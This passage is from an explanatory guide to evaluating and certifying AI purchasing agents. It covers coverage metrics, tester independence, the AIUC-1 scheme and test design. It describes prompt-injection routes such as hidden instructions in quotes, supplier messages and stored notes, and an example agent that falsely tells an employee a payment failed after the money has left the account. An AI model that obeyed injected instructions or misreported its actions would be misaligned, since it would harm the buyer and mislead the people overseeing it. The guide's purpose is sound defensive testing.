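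Payment-card security has similar categories. The PCI Security Standards Council owns the standards in that field, including one for 3-D Secure, a system that verifies cardholders during online purchases. In *Can a PCI 3DS Assessment result in a finding of "Compliant" ...*, the Council says assessors cannot give a finding of "Compliant" if they have left any requirement untested. It also expects them to do appropriate testing before they mark a requirement "N/A". For partial assessments under PCI DSS, its main standard, the Council wants the report to show which requirements the assessor tested and which they did not.

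A missing safeguard counts as a failure if the hazard it guards against exists. If the purchasing agent had no stop command, an employee would have no way to halt a run that was placing wrong orders. The criterion would therefore still apply, even though the developer might argue that there is nothing to test. Similarly, the PCI Security Standards Council has assessors mark a PCI DSS requirement "Not in Place" even when a law prevents the company from meeting it.

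The purchasing agent has a stop command in production, but the copy that the developer gave the tester lacks it, perhaps because the command belongs to a control panel outside the test environment. The tester cannot tell whether the command works, so the result is undetermined.

### Calculating coverage and conformity

The tester checked the other five applicable criteria. The agent ordered only from approved suppliers, waited for approval above EUR 5,000, ignored the hidden instructions in the tests and stayed within its limits. It failed the criterion on reporting tool failures because, after an injected timeout, it told the employee that a payment had failed although the money had left the account.

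Let n be the number of applicable criteria, t the number tested and p the number passed. Two shares summarise the results:

- Coverage = t/n = 5/6, or 83%
- Demonstrated conformity = p/n = 4/6, or 67%

Demonstrated conformity is the share of applicable criteria that the agent has been shown to meet. The share it actually meets could be higher, because the stop command may work perfectly well. With u as the number of undetermined criteria, and taking the other results as correct, the actual share lies in this range:

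p/n ≤ actual conformity ≤ (p + u)/n

For the purchasing agent, the range runs from 67% if the stop command fails to 83% if it works. Reporting either figure alone would assume a result for the stop command, which was not tested. The width of the range is u/n, the share of applicable criteria left untested, so testing more of them narrows it. Naik and colleagues also report a range when they could not check an essential safeguard, and use the lower end as the headline figure.

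Other ways of counting make the same results look better:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Criteria passed, out of all applicable criteria | 4/6 = 67% |
| The same, but without the untested criterion | 4/5 = 80% |
| Inapplicable criteria counted as passes | 6/8 = 75% |
| Both changes together | 6/7 = 86% |

The 80% figure cannot be the agent's conformity with all six criteria, because testing the stop command would change it to either 67% or 83%. Leaving out untested criteria also rewards a developer for preventing tests. If the developer had also prevented the test of reported failures, the agent would have passed four out of four criteria and scored 100%, with a third of the applicable criteria untested.

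If inapplicable criteria count as passes, adding irrelevant criteria raises an agent's score. With ten added criteria about driving a car, the purchasing agent "passes" 16 out of 18, or 89%. Research measures can have a similar problem. Kahani and Bagherzadeh define coverage as 1 when there is nothing to cover, so a system with no forbidden tools gets a perfect score for testing them. This convention avoids division by zero, but "not applicable" is more useful to a buyer.

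Even correct percentages depend on which criteria are listed. If the company adds the criterion about confidential prices and nobody tests it, coverage falls to 5/7 (71%) and demonstrated conformity to 4/7 (57%), though the agent hasn't changed. The percentages also give every criterion the same weight, whereas a company may care far more about unapproved payments than about a late error message. Reports should therefore always include the individual results with the percentages.

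### Coverage within a criterion

Tests of a criterion may still leave large gaps in coverage. The third criterion forbids orders, payments and messages that the employee did not ask for. Untrusted text reaches the agent by five routes, so there are 15 combinations of route and action.

The earlier wording of the criterion covered only web pages, quotes and catalogues. If the tester tried all three actions with each of these routes, the tests would cover nine of the 15 combinations, or 60%. The other six all involve supplier messages or stored notes, so the tests would provide no evidence about those two routes. Nine combinations spread over all five routes would also give 60%, but with at least one test on each route. This is a reason to report which combinations were missing as well as how many. The criterion should also be reworded to include the two routes found during the inventory.

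The buyer and tester should agree beforehand on what counts as a pass. If a pass requires tests on every route, the third criterion is undetermined. Demonstrated conformity then falls to 3/6, and the range widens to between 50% and 83%.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure coverage below the level of a criterion. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses five measures, for tools, paths, states, boundaries and models. The simplest, tool coverage, is the fraction of an agent's tools that it uses during the tests, so using 3 of 10 tools gives 0.30. This measure ignores how the agent uses each tool, so one EUR 20 order for pens would cover the purchasing agent's payment function without testing the approval limit. *AgentAssay* measures the variety of inputs separately, as part of boundary coverage.

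Other measures come from ordinary software testing. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) measured two of them on an agent that assists drivers. Statement coverage is whether the tests execute each statement in the code, and branch coverage is whether they execute each branch, or path the program can take at a decision. The approval check in the purchasing agent's harness has two branches, one for payments that need approval and one for payments that do not, so testing it with a thousand small orders would cover only one branch.

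Existing tests often have this gap. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined decisions in agent harnesses that depend on the model's output and counted how many had tests for every outcome. Of the 165 decisions that handle tool actions, the tests covered every outcome for 63, covered only some outcomes for 38, and never reached the other 64. Of the 30 decisions that enforce a policy, they covered every outcome for 15. The policy sample is small but more relevant to safety, and the untested outcomes in half of it are a good reason to ask a developer for branch coverage of its approval step.

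Prohibitions need particular care, since an agent may comply only because nothing prompted it to do otherwise. If a hundred employees only order pens, the rule requiring approval for payments above EUR 5,000 is still untested. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore do not accept the absence of a call as evidence that a restriction works. They require a visible event, such as a refusal, a block by the harness or an attempt to use the forbidden tool. They had a language model write requests designed to elicit forbidden tool calls, and agents attempted such calls for 23 of 248 restrictions. The other 225 were each tested with at most five attempts, in a single round with one fairly small model, so they may well fail under tougher tests.

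A scenario can also fail to produce the situation it was written for. In one of the paper's examples, the test was supposed to make an English-speaking assistant hand a user over to a Spanish-speaking one. In the first three attempts, the assistant answered the request itself, once in English and twice in Spanish. It handed the user over only when the fourth request explicitly mentioned being connected to someone else. Across the ten systems, the generated requests triggered 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses, though the paper's summary gives 54 of 75. For the purchasing agent, a hidden instruction in a quote tests nothing if the agent never opens the quote. A combination should count as tested only if the record shows that the text reached the model.

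Coverage of 100% may also mean only that the list of things to cover was short. *FLARE* (2026), a tool that generates varied inputs for testing multi-agent systems, was tried on a range of applications. Many were so simple that ordinary runs were enough to achieve basic coverage of their behaviour.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Fifteen combinations are manageable, but each added factor multiplies the number. The size of the order may matter, because an agent might be more careful above the approval limit. The language of the hidden instruction may matter too. With two order sizes and two languages, the 15 combinations become 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60.

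Pairwise testing reduces this number. The tester chooses a set of tests in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. With only two factors, this means testing every combination, so it would not have saved the tester any of the original 15. With four factors, 15 tests are enough here instead of 60. Each cell below is one test, showing whether the order is below or above EUR 5,000 and the language of the hidden instruction:

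| Route | Hidden instruction to order | Hidden instruction to pay | Hidden instruction to send a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Below, English | Above, English | Below, German |
| Quote | Above, German | Below, German | Above, English |
| Catalogue entry | Below, English | Above, English | Below, German |
| Supplier message | Above, German | Below, German | Above, English |
| Stored note | Below, English | Above, English | Below, German |

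Every route and every action occurs with both sizes and both languages, and each language occurs with both sizes. If the agent obeys all German instructions in quotes, two of the tests will reveal it.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that occurs only when three factors combine. For example, the table has no test in which a quote contains text meant to trigger a payment during an order above EUR 5,000. The method relies on an assumption from conventional software that most faults depend on one or two factors. This assumption is less safe for a language model, whose behaviour can change with small differences in wording.

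Risk-based selection puts more tests where a failure would be worse or more likely. The risk assessment clause of ISO/IEC 42001 describes this reasoning. The organisation assesses the possible consequences and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood of each risk, then determines the level of risk and sets priorities. For the purchasing agent, payments should get more tests than messages because money is hard to recover. Supplier messages should get more than catalogue entries if anyone can send a message but only approved suppliers can edit the catalogue. The tester might begin with supplier messages designed to trigger payments and test them with both sizes and both languages. Stored notes with the same aim could come next, because one malicious note can affect many later runs.

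This approach is weak because it relies on estimates of likelihood, usually made with little data about attacks on agents. An overlooked route gets a low priority and few tests, so nobody finds out that the estimate was wrong. A small pairwise test set protects against this by covering every route, and the tester can spend the remaining time on the highest-risk combinations.

### Why no finite list is complete

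Each cell of the table stands for an unlimited number of texts. A supplier can phrase a hidden instruction as an order, a polite request, an invoice reminder or a message from the employee's manager, and an agent that ignores one version may follow another. An agent with five tools can also make ten tool calls in 5¹⁰ different sequences, almost ten million, even before counting different suppliers and amounts. Koch notes that an agent can look harmless at every step and still do something unacceptable over the whole run, so testing each tool separately isn't enough.

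*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measured how much existing benchmarks leave out. The study derived safety rules from the cases in a benchmark, generated new cases of unsafe tool use and counted how many the rules failed to cover. For an email agent, the uncovered share was 56% with GPT-4o mini, 52% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 28% with Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-4o mini, a simpler method of generating cases found only 32% uncovered, so a weak search for gaps can make a benchmark seem more complete than it is. The percentages may not hold for current models, since those tested are older. The study concludes that more test cases bring broader coverage but that completeness "remains unattainable in practice".

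Test coverage is weakest where inputs can vary most. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* reports that existing tests fully covered only 18% of the harness decisions that depended on model-generated content, and 22% of those that depended on the agent's accumulated context. The tests covered tool actions better, possibly because these usually follow a fixed format, which makes them easier to vary systematically.

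A fixed format also helps when designing an agent. If the harness holds every payment above EUR 5,000 until a manager approves it, the tester can check this with a limited number of amounts, payment routes and approval states, regardless of what text persuaded the model to pay. If the only safeguard is the model's ability to recognise malicious text, the tester has to sample from an unlimited set of possible texts. A coverage figure for that sample should give its denominator and the number of different texts, for example "nine of 15 combinations, with ten texts in each".

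## Who should perform the tests

The developer of the purchasing agent could run the tests most cheaply, because it already has the code, the logs and a test environment, but it also gains the most from a pass. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, has said that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports her argument that this can bias evaluations and make their results hard to apply outside the original setting.

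According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that develop the most capable AI models, outside assessors can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. A buyer should know which of these it is paying for. For example, a specialist who works under the developer's direction can supply expertise but is little help to a buyer who suspects that the developer left out the hardest tests.

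### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems and software, divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence: the testers did not help to build the system, and they form their own understanding of what could go wrong. Engineers who believe that every payment goes through the payment function may never check whether the agent can pay by card in its browser.
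- Managerial independence: an organisation separate from the developers chooses what to test, how and when, and it can report its findings without the developers' approval. A test team lacks this if the head of product can drop the stop-command test a week before launch.
- Financial independence: the developers do not control the testing budget, so they cannot end an awkward investigation by withholding money.

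A tester can be independent in one respect but not in others. If the developer hires a laboratory, gives it a list of scenarios and pays on delivery of the report, the laboratory's staff are technically independent, but the developer controls the test plan and the money. IEEE 1012 generally calls for full technical, managerial and financial independence when a failure could cost lives or cause very large losses, and it accepts weaker arrangements for less critical systems.

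Because a tester may also hope for further contracts, the buyer should ask about future work, investments and anything else the tester sells.

### Six possible testers

The table shows how each type of tester usually compares. Individual contracts can make a tester more or less independent than its type suggests.

| Tester | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
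| Separate team inside the developer | Yes, if it did not build the agent | Partial | No | Its employer gains from a pass |
| Customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often lacks skill and access |
| Non-profit evaluator | Yes | Usually | Depends on its funders | Uncertain funding |
| Commercial laboratory | Yes | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer does not pay | Wants repeat business |
| Audit firm | Yes | Depends on the contract | Only if the developer does not pay | May know more about controls than about agents |
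| Government institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely to test an ordinary business agent |

A separate team inside the developer can find faults early and has access to everything. However strict the team is, its evidence is not independent, because its employer sells the agent. The buyer can still use the team's work by asking for the full records and repeating some of the tests.

The customer loses money if the agent fails, so it has good reason to test honestly. It also knows things outsiders don't, such as which suppliers it removed from the approved list last month. But the department that chose the agent may want it to pass so that its own project isn't delayed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs the AIUC-1 certification scheme, recommends that banks have high-risk AI systems reviewed by people separate from both development and day-to-day operation. It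 made this recommendation in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Applied to the purchasing agent, the recommendation means that the customer's risk team should run the tests instead of the purchasing department.

A non-profit evaluator has no shareholders who profit when an agent passes, but it still needs funding. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for independent assessments as unpredictable and too small to sustain the field. An evaluator that relies on a developer's goodwill for access may also hesitate to publish a harsh report.

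Commercial laboratories and audit firms have more staff and a steadier income, which comes from the companies that hire them. Audit firms are also used to following professional rules on independence. However, they traditionally examine controls and evidence, and an auditor who can confirm that a company reviews its approval settings every quarter may not know how to write a prompt injection.

Government institutes have no commercial reason to favour a developer. Ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and the European Union, cooperate on the science of AI evaluation through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI", which suggests that the institutes expect others to do much of the testing.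 A company buying a purchasing agent can use their methods, but it can hardly expect the institutes to test the agent.

### Checking that the tester is competent

Independent testers also need the competence to find faults. Two international standards set requirements for testers and certifiers. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to use suitable methods, validate the ones they develop themselves, train and authorise their staff, keep records that allow someone to repeat the work, and monitor whether their results are valid, for example by comparing them with other laboratories' results. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. It requires that the person who decides on a certificate did not carry out the evaluation, and it forbids certifiers to act as consultants on the products they certify.

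Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 covers only a list of specific tests, called the scope. A laboratory may be accredited to test network equipment but not agents, so the buyer needs to read the scope as well as the certificate. The same caution applies to accreditation for auditing AI management systems, because such an audit does not test whether an agent can be tricked into paying a false invoice. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* outlines the rules for this accreditation, which cover conflicts of interest, financing and auditors' AI knowledge.

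Few people have every skill that the purchasing agent's tests require. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the audit firm Schellman, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who can assess controls and evidence. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. A buyer may therefore need a team with both, plus someone who understands payments.

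The buyer can also check the tester's competence by providing a copy of the agent with planted faults. For example, an engineer outside the test team might add five faults, including an approval step that ignores orders in foreign currency and a stop command that takes effect only after the current order. If the tester finds only three, a clean report on the real agent would justify only limited confidence. Five faults are too few for a precise estimate, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but the check can reveal a weak tester before the buyer relies on the tester's report.

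### What the tester must see

The tester's access determines which tests are possible. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (fathomai) states that the access an evaluator receives ends up shaping the whole methodology. A tester with only the purchasing agent's chat window can ask for EUR 8,000 of furniture and read the reply, but cannot establish whether money moved, whether the harness held the payment or whether another route bypasses the approval step.

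For the six criteria that apply to the purchasing agent, the tester needs:

- the production configuration, including the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and stored notes
- the parts of the harness code that handle payments, approvals, limits and stop commands
- complete records of tool calls, with their parameters and results
- test accounts in the payment and supplier systems, with logs that the developer cannot edit
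- a way to inject errors, timeouts and hostile supplier text
- the control panel from which staff stop a run
- notice of any change to the agent during the tests

Developers may object that prompts and code are trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement can usually deal with this, or the tester can inspect the code on the developer's premises. If the developer still refuses, the affected criteria are undetermined.

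AIUC advises against relying on a model's written reasoning, which some developers may offer in place of detailed logs, because it may not reflect the steps the model actually took. The company prefers records of what the agent received, which tools it called, which permissions it used, who approved its actions and what followed. For example, if the model writes "I will wait for the manager" but the payment log shows a transfer one second later, testers should use the log to decide the result.

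The tester also needs the right to publish. Without it, a developer could hire three laboratories and show buyers only the best report. The unpublished security results for HubSpot's Breeze are a milder case. A contract can protect the tester with terms such as these:

1. The developer may correct factual errors and ask the tester to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it cannot veto a finding.
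2. The developer has a fixed period, for example 30 days, to repair serious faults before publication.
3. The tester may disclose that a test took place even if the developer ends it early.
4. The fee does not depend on the result, and the developer cannot withhold it over an unfavourable finding.

If full publication is impossible, the tester should at least be able to send the complete report to the relying party without going through the developer.

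### How AIUC-1 divides the work

AIUC-1 is the main certification scheme written specifically for agents. AIUC launched it in 2025, and Schellman (2026) calls it the product of a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. AIUC publishes new releases of the standard, including one dated 15 July 2026. The roles are as follows:

| Task | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | AIUC, with its consortium |
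| Choosing the agent and the auditor | The vendor |
| Accrediting auditors | AIUC |
| Auditing controls | An accredited audit firm |
| Running the technical tests | AIUC |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC |
| Offering insurance | AIUC |

AIUC says that outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical evaluations and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. The British certifier BSI also offers the audit, which it describes as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, received full accreditation in November after AIUC had watched it audit Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. Sensiba says the auditor's work includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs.

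Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a vendor usually needs about four to ten weeks to complete the process. According to Schellman, AIUC's team helps the vendor close any gaps found in an initial search, which can include writing policies and technical work. AIUC then tests the agent against attacks based on real incidents, and finally the auditor examines the evidence. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that there are more than 5,000 test scenarios.

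The certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the technical tests take place at least every three months. Six requirements call for a third party to run these tests, which cover resistance to attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, customer-defined risks, invented facts and tool calls. The tool-call test is the most relevant to the purchasing agent because it includes attempts to make the agent take unauthorised actions.

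### Which AIUC-1 controls are optional

The July 2026 release has 51 active requirements. Each one lists controls that a vendor "should" have, and most also list controls that it "may" have. AIUC calls the latter supplemental, and some whole requirements are optional. The purchasing agent's six applicable criteria compare with the scheme as follows:

| Criterion | Closest control in AIUC-1 | Status |
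|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | Limits on tool calls (D003), with third-party tests (D004) | "Should", but the scheme does not mention supplier lists |
| Human approval above EUR 5,000 | Human approval for sensitive tool operations (D003.4) | Supplemental |
| No action on instructions in supplier content | Adversarial tests, including prompt injection (B001) | "Should" |
| A step and spending limit | Rate limits and transaction caps (D003.2) | "Should", but without a limit on steps |
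| A working stop command | Ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the system (C009) | Optional requirement |
| Reported tool failures | Tests for invented facts (D002) | "Should", but only indirectly relevant |

A vendor could therefore earn the certificate for a purchasing agent with neither an approval step nor a tested stop command. This flexibility can be reasonable, since an agent that can spend only EUR 20 a day may not need a manager's approval. AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board treats human approval as one of several ways to control consequential actions, alongside value limits, dual control and automated monitoring. But a buyer who needs the approval step has to ask whether the vendor selected that control and whether anyone tested it. The vendor could also add unapproved payments to the risks tested under the requirement for customer-defined risks.

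For misuse in cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the scheme's "should" controls consist of test results from the company that made the underlying model. A third-party certificate can therefore contain first-party evidence, although these particular risks matter little for an agent that buys chairs.

Vendors tend to describe the certificate more confidently than AIUC does. Fieldguide (2026), which sells agents to audit and advisory firms, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in its clients' work. AIUC says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and that a vendor's certificate does not show that a particular customer has configured the agent properly.

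### The conflict of interest in AIUC-1

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, reports Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC writes the framework, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies that issue debt pay the agencies that rate it, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so a firm known for easy audits may win more business.

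Zeltser also reports the AIUC founders' reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This fits the design Insurance Journal (2025) describes, in which safer systems get better insurance terms. The history of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s, offers some support too. Insurers backed it because they paid for the fires that faulty products caused.

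Insurance gives AIUC the strongest incentive to certify carefully if AIUC bears a large share of the losses and most certified vendors buy the cover. If another insurer pays the claims and AIUC mainly earns fees or commissions, a bad certificate costs AIUC much less. If the vendor is uninsured, a bad certificate costs AIUC nothing in claims. Even an insurer that pays every claim may accept a risky agent at a higher premium, and a policy limit caps the insurer's loss but not the customer's. AIUC also collects certification fees immediately, whereas large claims may take years. A buyer can ask AIUC who underwrites the policy, how much of each claim AIUC pays itself and whether the vendor is insured. Without those answers, the buyer has little reason to rely on this incentive.

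Helping vendors to close gaps is a separate problem that insurance does not remove. If AIUC's staff help to build the approval step and then test it, they may overlook the same unusual payment route both times. ISO/IEC 17065 would probably class such help as consultancy and forbid certifiers to provide it. Desai, whose firm audits for the scheme, writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped to design the controls under review. Her point is about evaluators in general, but it applies to AIUC's role. Schellman says that it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice, which protects the independence of the audit but not of the technical tests.

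Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's $15 million seed round included money from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude models power many agents. One investor's personal stake is weak evidence of influence over test results, but a tester should disclose such a relationship to buyers comparing agents built on competing models.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance and warns that relying on few providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". Its own scheme has this weakness because one company runs the technical tests for every certificate. If AIUC's scenarios never include a malicious note stored in an earlier run, the scheme has not tested any certified agent against that attack.

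In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants. The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used examination of a service company's controls. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reports that the partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and quarterly retests.

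The partnership links AIUC-1 to a profession with established rules on independence, and it will probably bring in more auditors. But it does little about the conflict of interest in testing. Two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba still described AIUC as the body that accredits auditors and conducts the technical evaluations.

An AIUC-1 certificate is better evidence about an agent than a management-system certificate, because someone has attacked the agent and recorded the results. A buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the annual report, and have a different tester check the criteria that matter most.

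### Who should pay

Most of these conflicts come from letting the tested company choose and pay its tester. An experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured what happens when this changes. The state required certain polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

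- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant's reading as compliant, and plants in the new system reduced their pollution. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors alone cannot explain the improvement.

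This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, but it comes from one industry in one state. The researchers introduced several changes at once, so the trial does not isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. The regulator could also punish plants and auditors, a power that a private buyer of software lacks.

A group of companies that buy similar agents could copy much of the Gujarat design. They could pay into a common fund, approve several laboratories and draw one at random to test each agent for a fixed fee. A second laboratory would check a sample of the first one's work. It should repeat some of the first laboratory's scenarios and also write new ones, because a tester can produce a misleading pass with accurate records by choosing easy scenarios, and repeating those would give the same pass. In Gujarat, a false report usually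 meant a false number, which a second measurement could expose.

Tech Policy Press has published a related proposal for frontier AI companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. Pooling would weaken the tie between a developer and its assessor. But the Forum is the developers' own association and would help set up the fund, so the companies might still influence which assessors get work. Letting a regulator or buyers assign assessors would bring the proposal closer to the Gujarat system.

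### What US measures ask of outside assessors

The spring 2025 version of California's SB 813, one of several proposals by American policymakers for organising outside assessment, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Because this defence would have made certificates valuable and developers could choose their certifier, a lenient body could have attracted many customers.

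California's AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and that the agency let people report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A public register would help a buyer identify an auditor and check whether it has a record of misconduct, but enrolment alone would not show that the auditor can test an agent.

At federal level, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Desai, developers should monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee oversees the findings and the company's response. Desai criticises the accord because it does not define who is qualified to assess, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two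 companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter rules, since her firm sells accredited assessments, but a buyer would still find it hard to compare those two companies.

Desai proposes three remedies: minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their methods and commercial relationships, and independent review of their work. A buyer can require all three in its own contract without waiting for a law.

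Even a rigorous audit of a frontier developer would not test every agent built on its models. An auditor might confirm that the developer controls access to its most capable model and responds properly to incidents, but another company may supply the payment function and approval step for a purchasing agent built on one of the developer's models.

### Matching independence to the harm

Full independence is expensive, and a buyer doesn't need it for every criterion. A workable rule is to estimate the harm if one criterion fails and choose the tester accordingly. For unwanted payments, the estimate can use three measures that AIUC recommends to banks for tracking their exposure to agents: the size of transactions, their speed and the time needed to stop them. If v is the largest possible payment, r the number of payments per hour, d the hours before someone stops the agent and B the money in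 the account, the largest loss is:

E = min(B, v × r × d)

Suppose the purchasing agent's stop command and spending limit both fail on a Friday evening. The agent places ten orders an hour, each for EUR 4,900, which is below the approval limit, and nobody notices for 14 hours. The orders total EUR 686,000, but the account holds only EUR 200,000, so the loss is EUR 200,000. If the approval step fails instead, a single payment could empty the account. A false message about a failed payment might cause one duplicate order of EUR 8,000, which the supplier would probably refund.

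| Harm if the criterion fails | Minimum level of independence |
|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse | A team inside the developer that did not build the agent, with records the buyer can check |
| Costly to the buyer, but bearable | The buyer's risk team, or a laboratory that the buyer chooses and pays |
| Ruinous, irreversible or borne by people who did not accept the risk | A tester with technical, managerial and financial independence, chosen by neither the developer nor the department that wants the agent, with back-checks by a second tester |

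The buyer has to decide what counts as a small or ruinous loss. For a large company, the tests of approval and stopping belong in the middle row, and the test of failure messages in the first. A small firm that would go bankrupt after losing EUR 200,000 needs the last row for approval and stopping, unless it reduces the possible loss. It could ask its bank to limit payments from that account to EUR 20,000 a day. This would cut the possible loss by 90% and may well cost less than a second laboratory, provided that someone checks that the limit works.

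Money is a poor measure of harm to other people. If a hospital used the same agent to order medicines, a wrong order worth EUR 50 could injure a patient who had no say in the purchase. The criteria that prevent such an order would therefore belong in the last row.

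## Designing and running the tests

NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on evaluating AI, calls for test procedures to be repeatable. Tests of an agent are hard to repeat because its model, the websites it visits and its stored notes can all change between runs. The tester therefore starts by freezing as much as possible. The tester then sets up a safe copy of the agent's surroundings, prepares a set of scenarios, runs the agent through them, and judges each run by what changed in the copy.

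### Freezing and recording the configuration

Before the first run, the tester records every part of the configuration, including details that are easy to overlook:

- how much randomness the model's settings allow
- the approval limit and the spending caps
- the approved supplier list and the agent's stored notes, as they stand that day
- any filters that the model's provider runs on its own servers

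For files, the tester can also record a hash, a short code computed from the contents. Any edit produces a different hash, so comparing hashes at the start and end of the test shows whether someone changed a prompt. A tester can't compute a hash for a model that runs on a provider's servers, but can request a dated version of the model instead of "latest" and run the same small set of orders on the first and last day. A large shift in behaviour suggests that the model changed, but a small one may be ordinary randomness.

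Developers are most tempted to change an agent after it fails a test. For example, a developer might see a purchasing agent misreport a payment, add a line to its prompt and ask the tester to carry on. The runs before and after the edit would then test two different agents, and a combined pass rate wouldn't describe either one. It is better to finish the planned runs on the original version and test the edited one as a new configuration.

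### Building a test copy

The copy should use the production model, prompts, harness and permissions, with substitutes only for things that could cause harm. For the purchasing agent, the substitutes are a simulated bank, copies of supplier websites, and employee and manager accounts that the tester controls.

Each substitute is a difference from production that could affect the results, so the tester should list them all. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Two OpenAI models took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) relays AISI's list of differences: the network had no security staff to respond to an attack, no real users and no cloud services, and one Windows protection was off because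 it worked badly in the simulation. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Without this list, a reader could easily take the result as proof that the models can break into any well-defended company.

The list for the purchasing agent could look like this:

| Part | Production | Test copy | Possible effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Transfers take hours to settle | Transfers settle at once | Faults caused by slow transfers stay hidden |
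| Supplier websites | Change daily | Copies from a single day | The agent never meets a redesigned page |
| Manager | A busy person who may answer late or vaguely | The tester, following a script | The script may omit replies that would confuse the agent |
| Stored notes | Accumulate over months | A snapshot | Problems that build up slowly stay hidden |
| Stop command | In a separate control panel | Missing | The stop-command criterion remains undetermined |

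The tester can check the copy by replaying, say, twenty past orders from the production logs and comparing the tool calls. Slightly different search terms are harmless, but if the copy skips the check against the approved supplier list, something is wrong with it. Even a good copy has limits, because, as NIST warns, a system that works well in one evaluation may perform differently in deployment, where people interact with it in other ways.

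### Preparing the scenarios

The purchasing agent needs three groups of scenarios:

- Normal scenarios contain everyday work, such as an order for pens or an expensive purchase that the manager approves. These catch an agent that never buys anything.
- Faulty scenarios contain a breakdown without any bad intent. A catalogue lists a price in the wrong currency, or the payment system doesn't answer.
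- Hostile scenarios contain someone who wants to misuse the agent, such as a supplier who hides an instruction in a quote.

Before running each scenario, the tester writes down the starting state, the input, the event that must occur for the run to count, and the end state required to pass. This prevents the tester from adjusting the requirement to fit the result.

Testers should hold out some scenarios so that the developer does not see them before the test. NIST launched a programme that works this way in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, developers submit models and NIST tests them on data the developers cannot access. The programme starts with image and video models for science and public safety, but the same method works for agents. A tester might give the developer half of the approval scenarios for practice and keep the other half. If the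 agent then passes 98% of the shared scenarios but only 80% of equally difficult held-out ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the shared ones.

Running a held-out scenario can expose it, because each run sends the text to the model's provider and often to the developer's logs, where someone can read it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company agrees, where necessary, not to retain outside testers' data. Without a similar agreement, the tester should treat a scenario as known to the developer after its first run and write a new one for the next round.

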